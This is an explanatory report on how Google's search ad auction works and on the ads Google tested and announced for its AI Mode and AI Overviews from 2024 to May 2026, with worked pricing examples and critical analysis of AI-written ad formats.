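# Ads in Google's AI Mode: the formats announced in May 2026 and what followed

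## How Google search ads work and what AI Mode is

AI Mode is a form of Google Search that replies in prose. A user types or speaks a question, and one of Google's Gemini AI models writes an answer with links to web pages. The user can then ask follow-up questions. Google opened AI Mode to users in the United States in May 2025 and began testing ads in it the same month. On 20 May 2026, at Google Marketing Live, its yearly event for advertisers, the company announced ad formats designed for these answers, including one whose text Gemini writes to fit each question.

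Search ads are the largest part of Google's business. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that the "Search and other" category brought in about $63.3 billion of the roughly $127.6 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, made in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the search revenue comes through an auction that Google runs for every search.

### From the search to the charge

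An ordinary search ad consists of a headline, a short description and a link to the advertiser's site, under the label "Sponsored". The advertiser writes the text or lets one of Google's automated campaign types put it together. The advertiser also chooses keywords, the words and phrases it wants to match with people's searches, and sets a bid, the most it is willing to pay for one click.

Google's *The ad auction*, a help page for advertisers, gives the example of a man called Jose who searches for "pizza delivery". Google's software finds all the ads whose keywords match that phrase closely enough. It discards any that cannot run, such as those aimed at another country or disapproved by Google. It then gives each remaining ad a score, called Ad Rank, drops the ads that score too low, and orders the rest from highest to lowest. Jose sees these ads on his results page. Google charges an advertiser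 only if he clicks its ad, which opens the landing page (the page the ad links to). The next search for "pizza delivery" starts a new auction, which may well have a different result.

In its simplest form, Ad Rank is the bid multiplied by what Google calls the expected click-through rate, its estimate of how often people who see the ad will click it. The multiplication makes sense because Google earns nothing from an ad until someone clicks, so a high bid on an ad that few people click is worth little to it.

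Take three advertisers, and suppose that an ad needs a score of at least 0.02 to appear.

| Advertiser | Bid | Predicted click rate | Score | Position | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 5% | 0.10 | 1 | $1.80 |
| B | $3.00 | 3% | 0.09 | 2 | $1.33 |
| C | $1.00 | 4% | 0.04 | 3 | $0.50 |

B bids 50% more than A but still comes second because people click A's ad more often. To take first place, B would have to bid more than $3.33, the bid at which its score would equal A's 0.10.

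The last column is the cost per click, what the advertiser actually pays, which is lower than the bid in all three rows. According to Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, advertisers pay only what it takes to clear the minimum score and beat the competitor directly below. A has to beat B's score of 0.09 and has a click rate of 5%, so it pays 0.09/0.05 = $1.80 (give or take a cent, since Google rounds up). B has to beat C's score of 0.04, so it pays 0.04/0.03 = $1.33. C has nobody below it, so it pays just enough to reach the minimum score of 0.02, which is 0.02/0.04 = $0.50.

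A better ad therefore lowers the price an advertiser pays. If A rewrote its ad and the predicted click rate rose to 6%, its price would fall to 0.09/0.06 = $1.50 and its lead over B would widen. If A instead raised its bid to $10, it would still pay $1.80 in this simple version, because B's score sets the price.

### What goes into the real Ad Rank

Google's actual formula takes in a good deal more. Google's *About Ad Rank* has six factors:

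- the bid;
- the quality of the ad and its landing page;
- the minimum scores, or thresholds;
- the competitiveness of the auction;
- the context of the search;
- the expected effect of "assets", extras such as a phone number or additional links.

Quality includes the predicted click rate, the relevance of the ad, and how useful and easy to navigate the landing page is. Context covers the search terms, the person's location and device, the time of the search, and the other ads and results on the page. Google does not say how much each factor counts. Advertisers can see a Quality Score, which sums up Google's view of their ad, but they cannot calculate their Ad Rank as one can for A, B and C.

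The minimum scores also vary, because Google sets them during each auction, according to its *Ad Rank thresholds*. They are higher for low-quality ads and for places near the top of the page, and they depend on the person's location, the device and the subject of the search. In Google's example, five advertisers have Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and the minimum is 40 to appear above the search results and 8 to appear below them. The first two ads go above, the next two go below, and the last does not appear. The advertiser with 50 pays enough to clear the minimum of 40 even though the next advertiser has only 30, so an ad can be expensive without close competition.

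Google also departs from the simple model by giving ads with similar Ad Ranks similar chances of winning the position. As the gap in Ad Rank grows, the stronger ad becomes more likely to win, but its advertiser may also pay more per click for the added certainty. So A could not count on bidding $10 without paying more.

Google runs a separate auction for each ad location on the page, such as above or below the search results. The same ad can appear in both places.

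### Shopping ads

A text ad for running shoes describes them in words, while a Shopping ad shows a particular pair, with a photograph, the product's title, its price and the name of the shop. Unlike text ads, Shopping ads do not use keywords, according to Google's *About Shopping ads*. Google decides where to show them using product data from the retailer.

The retailer uploads a file of that data, the product feed, to a Google service called Merchant Center and links it to an advertising account. Each product in the file has attributes. Google's *About Product data* gives condition, availability and price as examples. Google uses these attributes to work out what the retailer sells, then shows the ads to people searching for those items. A clothes shop that wants to appear for "waterproof walking jacket" makes sure its feed describes the jacket as waterproof and for walking, rather than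 listing the phrase as a keyword.

Advertisers choose keywords by guessing what people will type. Product feeds matter for AI Mode because software can match the facts in them to questions nobody predicted.

### Revenue per query

What a search is worth to Google depends on how many ads appear, how often people click them and what each click costs:

revenue per query = ads shown per query × click rate × cost per click

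Suppose 1,000 people run the search that A, B and C are competing for, and they click at the predicted rates. A gets 50 clicks at $1.80, B gets 30 at $1.33 and C gets 40 at $0.50. The 120 clicks bring in $150, or 15 cents a query. The formula gives the same result, since three ads times an average click rate of 4% times an average cost per click of $1.25 is 15 cents.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for Google as a whole with any precision. Alphabet's quarterly filings report "paid clicks", but that measure includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet calculates cost per click by dividing its revenue from clicks by that total. It publishes both measures only as percentage changes from the year before, without the dollar price or the number of clicks.

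Google (2025) reported more than 5 trillion searches a year, or at least 1.25 trillion a quarter. Dividing quarterly revenue of $63.3 billion by that count gives a rough ceiling of about five cents per search, averaged over all searches, including those that show no ads. The true figure must be lower because the revenue includes ads outside Search and the search count dates from early 2025, before a period of strong growth.

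### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google has two kinds of AI-written answers, and the ads in them have different histories. An AI Overview is a summary that appears above the links on an ordinary results page. The person searching may not have wanted a summary and can scroll past it to the links.

AI Mode responds to a question with an answer instead of the page of links that ordinary Search returns. Google gave the example of someone who asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources. AI Mode replies with a step-by-step guide, from choosing a product to testing and launching the site, and includes links along the way. The person can then ask what to put on the site or who its audience is likely to be, and the next answer builds on the previous one. In ordinary Search, they would have to start a new search for each further question.

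When someone asks about things to buy, AI Mode can list individual products in its answer. These come from the Shopping Graph, Google's database of products on sale. It held more than 60 billion listings as of April 2026, by Google's count, and Google updates it billions of times a day, according to PPC Land, a trade news site that covers online advertising. Retailers' product feeds are among its sources, so the same jacket can appear in an answer as an unpaid entry one time and as an ad another time.

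The two products are getting harder to tell apart. In July 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Kanchwala reported that by October he was describing a merger of both with traditional Search. AI Overviews are still summaries above a list of results, and AI Mode is still a conversation, but a person may now move from one to the other in the middle of a search.

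### How many people use it, and for what

Shivani Mohan, who leads data science and user research for Search at Google, wrote in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (2026) that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly active users worldwide by 19 May 2026, a year after its American launch, and that queries had more than doubled every quarter. Four such quarters make at least a sixteenfold increase, though Mohan gave no starting number. The monthly total also includes people who tried AI Mode only once. Daily use is a stricter measure, and PPC Land reported more than 75 million daily users for February 2026. In July, Pichai repeated the billion-user figure and dated the growth from AI Mode's global expansion in October 2025.

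AI Mode queries are also three times as long as traditional ones on average, according to Mohan's figures and Pichai's remarks on the October 2026 earnings call. Follow-up queries in the United States have risen by more than 40% a month on average, according to Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights*, the fuller report behind Mohan's post. This growth rate doesn't measure what share of conversations go past the first answer, which an advertiser would want to know before paying for ads further down.

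Mohan's post gives the share of searches in the United States that use voice or images as more than one in six, but the fuller report gives that figure for *AI Mode* searches. On a Google podcast for advertisers on 28 October 2026, Mohan said one in six searches, without mentioning AI Mode or a country, and said that query length had tripled, without saying since when. Rijo (2026), in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*, noticed the missing qualifiers and traced both numbers to the May report. The one-in-six figure almost certainly refers only to AI Mode searches. That also fits the newest figure, from the October earnings call, which Kanchwala reported as one in five AI Mode searches involving voice, images or documents.

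### Where an ad can go in a written answer

An ordinary results page has fixed places for ads above and below the links. An AI Mode answer is mostly paragraphs with a few links, so it has no list of results to put ads above. Google can place an ad under the answer or inside it, but either placement interrupts the person's reading.

Suppose A, B and C compete for an answer that has room for only one ad. A still has to beat B, so it wins and pays $1.80 per click, as before. At a click rate of 5%, Google earns 9 cents from the query, compared with 15 cents from three ads. To make up the difference, A's ad would need two-thirds more clicks, or each click would have to cost two-thirds more. That could happen if a lone ad chosen to suit a detailed question draws more attention than one ad among three. It had not happened by October 2026, when Google gave lower earnings from AI Mode as one reason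 for slower growth in Search revenue, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*.

Longer questions are harder to match to keywords. An advertiser can list "pizza delivery" as a keyword, but a question about building a website on a small budget names no product, and a company that sells a website builder may never have thought to list those words. The need for its product becomes clear only in the answer, when the guide reaches the step of choosing a tool. Google therefore uses the answer as well as the question. Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google's ad products to advertisers, said on the October podcast that the company matches ads in AI search to "both the query and the content of the AI response", according to Rijo.

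PPC Land reported in May 2026 that Adthena, a company that tracks search advertising, had analysed 29.1 million queries and found that over 60% of ad appearances in AI Overviews were on searches of three or four words. This may be partly because many searches are short. Even so, this early evidence suggests that advertisers have little experience with the long questions people ask in AI Mode.

An AI Mode answer may also recommend products itself. A person who asks which espresso machine to buy can get three models by name, with prices and reasons, before seeing any ad. An ad for a fourth machine has to compete with that advice. If the maker of one of the three buys an ad, it pays for attention it was already getting free. An ad that appears as an entry in the list gains credibility from the entries around it, and only the word "Sponsored" sets it apart. Google's model writes the advice in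 AI Mode and Google sells ad space inside it, whereas on an ordinary results page Google sells space next to links to advice on other people's websites.

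## October 2024 to April 2026: the first ads in Google's AI answers

Google put ads in AI Overviews before it tried them in AI Mode. An AI Overview appears on an ordinary results page, where the usual ads can still run above and below it, so the only new ad space was inside the summary.

### Ads in AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google showed advertisers what ads inside an AI Overview would look like and said it would start testing them. In early October it launched them for people searching on phones in the United States. Some investors feared that AI summaries would hurt the search business, and Fortune (2024) described the rollout as a way to show them that expensive AI projects could bring in revenue.

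Google's *New ways for marketers to reach customers with AI Overviews and Lens* gives the example of someone who asks how to get a grass stain out of jeans. The AI Overview suggests household remedies and commercial stain removers, and it includes Shopping ads for stain removers under a "Sponsored" label. The person hadn't asked for a product, but Google matched the ads to the answer as well as the question, as it later did in AI Mode.

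The ads came from advertisers' existing campaigns, including Performance Max, an automated campaign type that runs across Google's services. Advertisers did not have to set anything up and could not opt out, according to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*.

Google extended the ads to desktop computers in the United States on 21 May 2025. On 19 December it added 11 more countries, including Australia, Canada, India and Nigeria, for searches in English. PPC Land (2026) reported that Google made no formal announcement and that advertisers found out from changes to its help pages.

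Ads inside the summaries were still rare by then. In November 2025 Adthena checked 25,000 results pages and found 13 with an ad inside an AI Overview, or 0.052%, according to PPC Land. Some of those pages may have had no AI Overview, so the share of AI Overviews with an ad could be higher. But even if only one page in ten had an AI Overview, the share would be about half a percent.

On the October 2025 earnings call, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said AI Overviews were making money at "approximately the same rate", by implication the same as ordinary search (Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025)). He was counting ads above, below and within the summary. If ads within it were as rare as Adthena found, nearly all of that money came from the ordinary ads around it, so we can infer little from the comparison about whether an ad inside an AI answer can be profitable.

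Outside measurements looked worse for Google. PPC Land cites Adthena research that found click rates on paid ads were 8 to 12 percentage points lower when an AI Overview appeared. It also cites the marketing agency Seer Interactive, which found that paid click rates on informational searches had fallen 68% since mid-2024. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, said in October 2025 that revenue with AI Overviews had been "relatively stable" because an overall increase in searches offset fewer ad clicks on some of them.

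Reid's explanation works only if any fall in revenue per query is small. Google had compared people who saw AI Overviews with people who did not, and measured a rise of just over 10% in searches of the kind that show the summaries. In the earlier example, 1,000 searches earn 15 cents each, or $150. With 1,100 searches, revenue per query can drop to about 13.6 cents before total revenue falls below $150. A 68% fall in clicks would outweigh the extra searches, but informational searches tend to carry few ads, so Reid and Seer could both be right.

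### The 2025 tests in AI Mode

Google was considering ads in AI Mode before it opened the product to everyone in the United States. In Search Engine Land's *Google is exploring ads in new AI Mode*, Melissa Mackey, who runs paid search at the agency Compound Growth Marketing, called the ads in AI Overviews "compelling" but said ads in AI Mode "could feel more intrusive to users".

Google began testing ads in AI Mode in May 2025. It said they might appear below or inside the answers, and it drew them from the same campaigns as its ads in AI Overviews. By August it was pitching the ads to agencies with slides, one of which listed text and Shopping ads, in English and in the United States. Ad Age obtained the slides and took them as a sign that Google was about to roll the ads out widely, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Pitching AI Mode Ads To Advertisers* (2025), but Google did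 not do so that year.

In October a rumour spread that ads in AI Mode were about to reach the European Union. Frederik Boysen wrote on LinkedIn that Google had just announced this on stage at its Google Access event. But the slide he photographed was about AI Overviews, and on it Google promised ads only in "select English markets by end of 2025". Search Engine Roundtable (2025) suspected a mix-up and asked Google, which replied that it had "not disclosed any plans to bring ads in AI Mode to the EU" and was testing them only in the United States. That reply didn't rule out an undisclosed plan. The December expansion fits the slide, though, because Google brought ads in AI Overviews to 11 more countries, none of them in the EU.

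Two weeks after the rumour, an analyst on the October earnings call asked how the longer questions in AI Mode affected advertisers' returns. Schindler said it was "too early to tell" and that Google would keep testing before it expanded the ads.

People outside Google began to notice the ads in November. Greg Sterling found some on a local search for heating and air-conditioning repair. Brodie Clark posted other examples on 21 November and said Google was showing ads in AI Mode "for the first time ever". A spokesperson told Engadget that the tests had been running for several months (*Google is testing ads in AI Mode*, 2025).

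Clark's ads were at the bottom of the answer. SISTRIX's *Google Ads Spotted in AI mode* (2025) called the format "quite rudimentary". It described a separate block marked "Sponsored", much like the ads in ordinary search, with a headline related to the person's question. SISTRIX, which makes software for tracking search results, saw the ads in only a very small percentage of answers. Google's review of the year (2025) still described ads in AI Mode as a test in the United States.

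### Why Google held back

Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, explained the caution in a Business Insider interview in January 2026, probably published on the 14th. The main news of the interview was Google's denial that it planned ads in its Gemini app, and Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, wrote on 16 January that Google had made that denial two days earlier.

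In the interview text that the Fresno Chamber of Commerce reposted, Taylor said that people have long exchanges with AI Mode and that ads shown too early can feel "intrusive" and create "a trust problem". Taylor gave the example of a new runner who asks how to prepare for a marathon later in the year. The runner wants training advice and may not be ready for an ad for performance running shoes. PPC Land adds that the runner is likely to be more receptive later in training, and quotes Taylor as wanting "a good sign that someone is ready to buy".

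The worry makes sense in AI Mode, where the ad appears next to Google's own advice. If the runner suspects that a shoe company influenced the training plan, they may distrust every later answer too.

Waiting also carries a risk, because the runner may end the conversation before a good moment for a shoe ad arrives. Pichai said in February 2026 that a "significant portion" of AI Mode queries led to a follow-up question, but he didn't give a number. The larger that portion is, the more often Google can wait for a better moment.

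Taylor gave no test results showing how much an early ad reduces trust. But the repair ads Sterling saw are consistent with the explanation, since someone looking for a local repair firm is usually ready to hire one.

Google could also wait, because it was already earning tens of billions of dollars a quarter from search ads. OpenAI was under pressure to show that it could become profitable, and on 16 January it announced that it would test ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers in the United States, for free users and subscribers to its $8-a-month plan. Taylor said Google had "no plans" for ads in the Gemini app, its separate AI assistant, because people go to Search to discover things, including products, and to Gemini to get tasks done.

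### Direct Offers

On 11 January 2026, Google began a pilot of Direct Offers, a format that lets retailers show discounts in AI Mode to shoppers who are close to buying. The discounts are labelled "Sponsored deal".

*New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (Srinivasan, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who hosts a lot of dinner parties and wants a stylish dining room rug that is easy to clean. AI Mode lists suitable rugs, and a retailer can add a discount, such as 20% off. The retailer sets up the offer in its advertising account, and Google's AI decides when to show it. Early partners in the pilot included Petco, e.l.f. Cosmetics, Samsonite, Rugs USA and merchants that use Shopify, the online shop platform. Google planned to add bundles and free shipping later, and it upgraded the pilot in May 2026.

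Whether such a discount raises profit depends on who sees it. Suppose a rug sells for $200 and costs the retailer $120, and 10 out of 100 shoppers would buy it at full price. The retailer makes $80 on each sale, for a total of $800. If all 100 shoppers see a 20% discount, the profit per rug falls to $40, and the retailer needs 20 buyers to make the same $800. If only the 90 who would otherwise leave see it, the retailer keeps the original $800 and each extra sale adds $40. The retailer therefore relies on Google to tell hesitant shoppers from those who have already decided to buy, and a long conversation in AI Mode gives Google more information for this than a few keywords do.

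Selective discounts also mean that people pay different prices for the same rug. Critics of the shopping tools Google announced that day warned of "surveillance pricing", in which companies set a person's price using what they know about that person. PPC Land (2026) reported Google's answer that its rules forbid merchants from showing prices higher than those on their own websites. The rule prevents surcharges, but a shopper who gets no offer still pays $40 more for the rug than one who does.

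Taylor said in the interview that Google was working with a specific set of advertisers on Direct Offers and had no date for wider availability.

### Checkout inside Google

The same announcement introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a technical standard for online shopping that Google developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. It lets AI agents (software that carries out tasks for people) communicate with retailers' systems about products, orders and payment. A retailer that supports UCP can work with any agent that also supports it, instead of needing a separate connection for each one.

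The protocol adds a "buy" button to AI Mode for shoppers. The shopper asks a question, picks a product from the answer, reviews the order and pays through Google Pay, using the card and address Google already has on file. The retailer remains the legal seller.

Checkout went live for products from Etsy and Wayfair in the United States around 11 February 2026. PPC Land reports that Target and Walmart offered it from 11 January, but Google's letter of 11 February listed both as "coming soon", so 11 January is probably the date of their announcements. In March, Google added features to the protocol and made it simpler for retailers to join, according to *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026).

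UCP is not an ad format, and unpaid product listings can have the button too. It matters for advertising because a search ad normally sends people to the retailer's site to buy, while checkout in AI Mode lets them go from the first question to a paid order without leaving Google.

### What Google told investors in February 2026

On 4 February Schindler told investors that Google had "significantly increased" its focus on AI Mode and was "in the early stages of experimenting" with ways to earn money from it (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026)). His examples were ads below the answer and Direct Offers.

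Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked how Google would raise revenue from AI search when people increasingly get what they need from the answer and not from links. Schindler talked about growth in searches, better matching of ads to long questions and advertisers' use of Google's AI tools, but gave no figure for AI Mode.

Investors had little reason to press the point. Revenue from "Search and other" had grown 17% from a year earlier to $63.1 billion, up from 15% growth the quarter before. Pichai also said Google had cut the unit cost of running Gemini by 78% during 2025, so even answers that earn nothing are cheaper to produce.

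### The February 2026 shopping format

A week after the call, Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs advertising and commerce at Google, published an annual letter to the advertising industry, *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026* (Srinivasan, 2026). She wrote that Google was testing a new shopping ad format in AI Mode.

The new February format advertises retailers that sell the products AI Mode recommends, in a section labeled "Sponsored" below the unpaid results. If AI Mode recommends a particular espresso machine, for instance, shops that stock it can pay to appear as places to buy it. An ordinary Shopping ad might promote a rival machine and so compete with Google's recommendation, whereas these ads concern only the choice of shop. The format also fits Taylor's concern about timing, since a person comparing shops is probably close to choosing a product.

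Srinivasan supported the format with a Google study of 4,773 people in the United States, conducted between October and December 2025. In the letter, Srinivasan gives one finding, that AI Mode is more helpful for shopping when people can easily compare a variety of brands and stores, but doesn't say how much more helpful or what the participants saw. The finding is weak evidence that people want the ads, because unpaid listings could allow the same comparison just as well.

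PPC Land reported that Google had "rolled out" the format, but Srinivasan wrote in the letter that Google was "testing" it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads New AI Mode Shopping Ad* (2026), published with screenshots the next day, also used the word "testing". Google was trying similar formats in other categories, such as travel.

Shopping ads in AI Mode predate Google Marketing Live 2026. Ordinary Shopping campaigns had been eligible for the tests since May 2025, and by February 2026 Google had built a shopping format specifically for AI Mode.

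### Sponsored stores

On 25 March 2026 Glenn Gabe, a search analyst, searched in AI Mode for men's chinos from Gap and clicked on one of the products. A side panel opened with prices, sizes and shops. A section called "Sponsored stores" appeared above the unpaid list, which was headed "All stores". Gabe wrote in Search Engine Roundtable's *Sponsored Stores Spotted in AI Mode* (2026) that it was the first time he had seen one there.

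The only sponsored store in the first section of the panel was Gap, with the chinos at $29. Gap also had an unpaid listing just below, at the same price. Because the search already named Gap, the ad probably brought the company few extra customers. Such an ad might be worth more for a product that many shops sell, where a retailer could pay to appear above cheaper rivals.

Google had not announced the unit, and PPC Land found no documentation on how retailers could buy it or whether it was a test. It may be a version of the February format, since both advertise shops for a product the person has already found. But this unit shows sponsored stores only after the person clicks on a product, which is a clearer sign of interest than the question alone.

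## May 2026: the ad formats announced at Google Marketing Live

Until spring 2026, text ads in AI Mode were much like those on an ordinary results page. Google set out to change that at Google Marketing Live on 20 May. "Now, you can ask Google anything, so the best ads must be answers," Srinivasan told the audience, as PPC Land reported in *Google Marketing Live 2026* (2026). Google presented four new formats and an upgrade to Direct Offers, some further along than others.

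### What Google was testing and what it promised

Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), the post that accompanied the event, said the company was testing two formats in AI Mode, Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers. Under a separate heading, it said two more, AI-powered Shopping ads and Business Agent for Leads, would come to Search "in the coming months". The table adds the countries and devices given in Search Engine Land's *Google tests new conversational ad formats in AI Mode and Search* (2026) and PPC Land's *Google's new AI Search ad formats reshape how brands reach buyers* (2026).

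| Format | Where | Status on 20 May 2026 | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Discovery ads | AI Mode | In test | United States, phones and desktop |
| Highlighted Answers | AI Mode | In test | United States, phones and desktop |
| AI-powered Shopping ads | Search more widely | Promised for later in 2026 | United States |
| Business Agent for Leads | Search more widely | Open beta | United States, English-language accounts |
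| Direct Offers upgrade | AI Mode | Pilot, with some features still to come | United States |

Many reports didn't distinguish between these. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Shopping Ads, Business Agent For Leads & Direct Offers* gives the impression that the Shopping ads are an AI Mode format. PYMNTS, in *Google Wants Ads to Talk Back in AI Search* (2026), described Business Agent for Leads as "embedded directly inside AI Mode". Google's own wording was also unclear. It introduced the Shopping ads as something for the coming months but then wrote "Now, if someone searches for an espresso machine". It also said that smart ads "aren't just for AI Mode", which leaves room for both formats to appear there eventually.

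Business Agent for Leads was further along than Google's post suggests. PPC Land reported that Google was testing it in education, car sales and real estate through an open beta, which lets advertisers use a product before its general release.

It was also unclear whether the AI Mode tests had begun. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Mode With New Ad Placements For Advertisers* reported that tests were expected, but that there was no confirmation of when the ads would start to appear. Drecksler (2026) wrote in *Google testing new AI-generated ad formats in AI Mode* that some users were already seeing the ads. Google described the tests in the present tense, so they had probably started on a small scale.

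Google made no promise about other countries. The Japanese version of its announcement, *Google Marketing Live 2026* (Srinivasan, 2026), opens with a note that the news is for the United States and that the timing for Japan is undecided. The Gemini app stayed free of ads, although Drecksler quotes Schindler as saying earlier that a format that works well in AI Mode "would transfer successfully to Gemini app".

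### Conversational Discovery ads

In Google's example, a person asks for low-maintenance ways to make their home smell "like those fancy spas or a rainy forest" without naming a product, brand or shop. AI Mode writes its usual unsponsored answer. Google also selects a relevant ad, and Gemini writes text for it that highlights the features this person is likely to care about.

Google's sample image shows an ad for a Pura fragrance diffuser, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Takeaways on Google's New AI Ad Features*. The ad has a description and pictures under a "Sponsored" label. Patterson (2026), in *Google's AI answers are starting to look like ads*, places it in a marked-off section just below the main answer. Roth (2026), in *Google Search's AI evolution includes more ads*, notes that it seems to fill the whole screen once the user scrolls to it.

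Gemini writes the ads, drawing words and images from brands' websites and marketing materials, as Drecksler reported. Suppose a diffuser company has web pages about its scents, its phone app and its refills. For the spa question, Gemini might write about a forest scent and how rarely the refills need changing. For someone who wants to get rid of cooking smells before guests arrive, it might advertise the same diffuser by saying how quickly it works. With ordinary search ads, the company would have to anticipate both questions and write an ad for each.

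Advertisers cannot build these ads themselves, according to Practical Ecommerce. They can influence the wording in advance with AI Brief, a tool in which they describe their brand, audience and limits in plain language.

At the event, Schindler justified the format to advertisers by saying that searches for ideas, with phrases such as "ideas for" or "which", were growing 30% faster than AI Mode searches overall, PPC Land reported. People who ask for ideas often have no product in mind yet.

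But Google had been wary of showing ads to these people. In January, Dan Taylor had worried about showing a shoe ad to a new runner who only wanted a training plan. The person who wants a nicer-smelling home is in a similar position, since they asked for methods and might be happy with one that requires no purchase, such as opening a window. Placing the ad below a complete answer may make it less of an interruption. Still, Google illustrated the format with an early, exploratory question, and it published nothing about how people in such a conversation react to the ad.

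### Highlighted Answers

When someone asks AI Mode for the best language apps for an upcoming trip, Gemini writes a list of recommendations. A Highlighted Answer is an ad that appears as an entry in that list. Google said ads must be "highly relevant" and "high-quality" to be eligible.

The sample ad is for Duolingo, a language-learning app. Roth said it sits at the bottom of the list, with information about the app's features. Search Engine Roundtable said it "kind of looks like part of the answer", though it has a "Sponsored" label.

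Gemini writes the unpaid recommendations, and Google assembles Duolingo's ad from material Duolingo has supplied. It is less clear how much of the ad's wording Gemini writes. In its post, Google described tailored writing only for Conversational Discovery ads, so a Highlighted Answer might keep more of the advertiser's wording. But Practical Ecommerce reported that Google chooses the text in both formats and may customise it.

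The February shopping format let shops pay to appear as sellers of products that AI Mode had already recommended. A Highlighted Answer lets a company pay to put its product among the recommendations, even if Gemini would have left it out.

Google did not say whether the ad replaces an unpaid recommendation or is added to the list. If Gemini would have recommended five apps and the ad replaces the fifth, the traveller loses an unpaid recommendation. An ad added in sixth place would only take a little of their time. The Duolingo sample looks like the less harmful case, because the ad comes last. But Google didn't promise to keep these ads at the bottom, and an advertiser would presumably pay more for first place.

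### The AI explainer

Both AI Mode formats include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer". Google says Gemini "evaluates and synthesizes information about a product or service". The resulting text appears beside the advertiser's own text and images.

Gemini therefore writes two parts of a Conversational Discovery ad. It builds the sales text from the diffuser company's own material, and the company can influence that text through AI Brief. The company neither writes nor edits the other part, the explainer. Gemini also writes the answer above the ad, so a person could read all three without seeing a sentence written by someone at the company.

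Google did not define "independent". PPC Land takes it to mean that Gemini produces the explainer without the advertiser's input, which is the most natural reading. However, Google earns money when someone clicks the ad, which is one reason to doubt how independent the text can be.

Google didn't say which sources Gemini uses to write the explainer, or whether an explainer can mention a product's faults. If Gemini relies on the diffuser company's website, the explainer will mostly reword the company's claims. If it also uses customer reviews, it could add something the sales text would omit, such as the cost of refills. Google said the explainer "ensures transparency and builds trust", but it gave no test results to support either claim.

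Shoppers would get little use from an explainer that never mentioned faults, but advertisers would find it awkward to pay for space next to criticism they couldn't remove.

### AI-powered Shopping ads

Google intends AI-powered Shopping ads for large purchases, such as a fridge or a television. The ads show the usual picture, title and price, along with a short text that Gemini writes at the time of the search to explain why the product may suit the person.

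Roth reproduced the text from Google's demonstration, in which someone searches for a "compact espresso pod machine" and sees an ad for the Nespresso Vertuo Up. The text opens with general buying advice that a good machine should make rich crema, heat up fast and have one-touch options for cup sizes and iced coffee. It then describes the advertised machine as slim, with a three-second heating time, six cup sizes and an iced coffee setting.

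Almost every point in the advice matches the machine. "Slim" also fits the shopper's request for something compact, so Gemini has clearly tailored the text to the search. A shopper who read only the first sentence might take it for neutral guidance on espresso machines, but it effectively lists this machine's strengths. The text also includes advice to check capsule compatibility, but the only detail it gives is that the machine uses Vertuo capsules. It leaves out whether capsules from other makers fit, which affects the cost of each cup.

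Google's claim of independence covers only the two AI Mode formats and not this explainer, although Gemini and not the advertiser writes text about the product in all three. For this explainer, Google told advertisers that Gemini would highlight "why your product may be the right choice", and the Nespresso text does that.

In July 2026, Brodie Clark spotted AI-written descriptions beside Shopping ads. Search Engine Land interpreted them as an extension of a small experiment on ordinary search ads.

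### Business Agent for Leads

Universities, builders and law firms rarely make a sale straight from an ad. They want a lead, meaning the contact details of someone who may become a customer, which they usually collect with a form. Business Agent for Leads puts a chatbot in the ad. A user presses a button to ask questions, and Gemini answers using the advertiser's website. The chatbot can then prompt the user to fill in a form.

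Google's main example is a student comparing universities. Its *42 launches redefining lead generation* gives the example of a homeowner who needs a contractor with experience of historic houses. The homeowner may have several questions before they are willing to leave a phone number, and may ask them when the contractor's office is closed.

The chatbot also screens prospects so that sales teams can concentrate on those who meet the advertiser's criteria, according to Google's product page *Business Agent for Leads*. The contractor might use it to turn away people who want a new house built. That saves phone calls, but if the chatbot wrongly rejects someone, the contractor may never learn of the lost customer.

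Google also tells advertisers there that answers based on their websites come "without the risk of hallucination or off-script answers". That promise is too strong. A language model is less likely to hallucinate, or make up false statements, when it is given the right web pages, but it can still misread a page, mix up two courses or answer a question that the site doesn't cover. The site may also be out of date. A student who gets the wrong application deadline from a university's own ad could have to wait a year to apply.

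### The Direct Offers upgrade

By May, participants in Direct Offers, Google's discount program, included Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal. Adegbola (2026) noted in *Google expands Direct Offers with AI-generated bundles, native checkout and travel deals* that the program was still a pilot for advertisers in the United States after the upgrade.

The first change was to extend the offers beyond AI Mode's "product viewer" to the answer itself, according to *Direct Offers*, another Google product page. The viewer is probably the panel that opens when a shopper picks out a product. If so, only people who had already picked one out saw a discount. In the answer, people can see a discount while they are still comparing, and it may affect which product they choose as well as whether they buy.

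The retailer reaches more shoppers this way, but Google knows less about each of them. A discount works best on shoppers who would otherwise leave, and Google can identify them less easily when they have just asked a first question than when they have clicked on a product and hesitated, as in the earlier rug example.

The second change was bundling. Advertisers would soon be able to upload discounts, giveaways and local coupons, list the products they were willing to include and set limits. Gemini would then put together a deal suited to the search. Adegbola reported that it would use the shopper's behaviour in AI search as well as the question.

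A bundle can cost a retailer much less than a discount that looks equally generous. On the $200 rug, a 20% discount saves the shopper $40 and cuts the retailer's profit from $80 to $40. If the retailer instead adds a free cleaning kit that normally sells for $40 but costs the retailer $15, its profit is $65. This works only if the shopper wants the kit. The dinner-party host who asked for an easy-to-clean rug probably does, and Gemini can use that request to choose the bundle.

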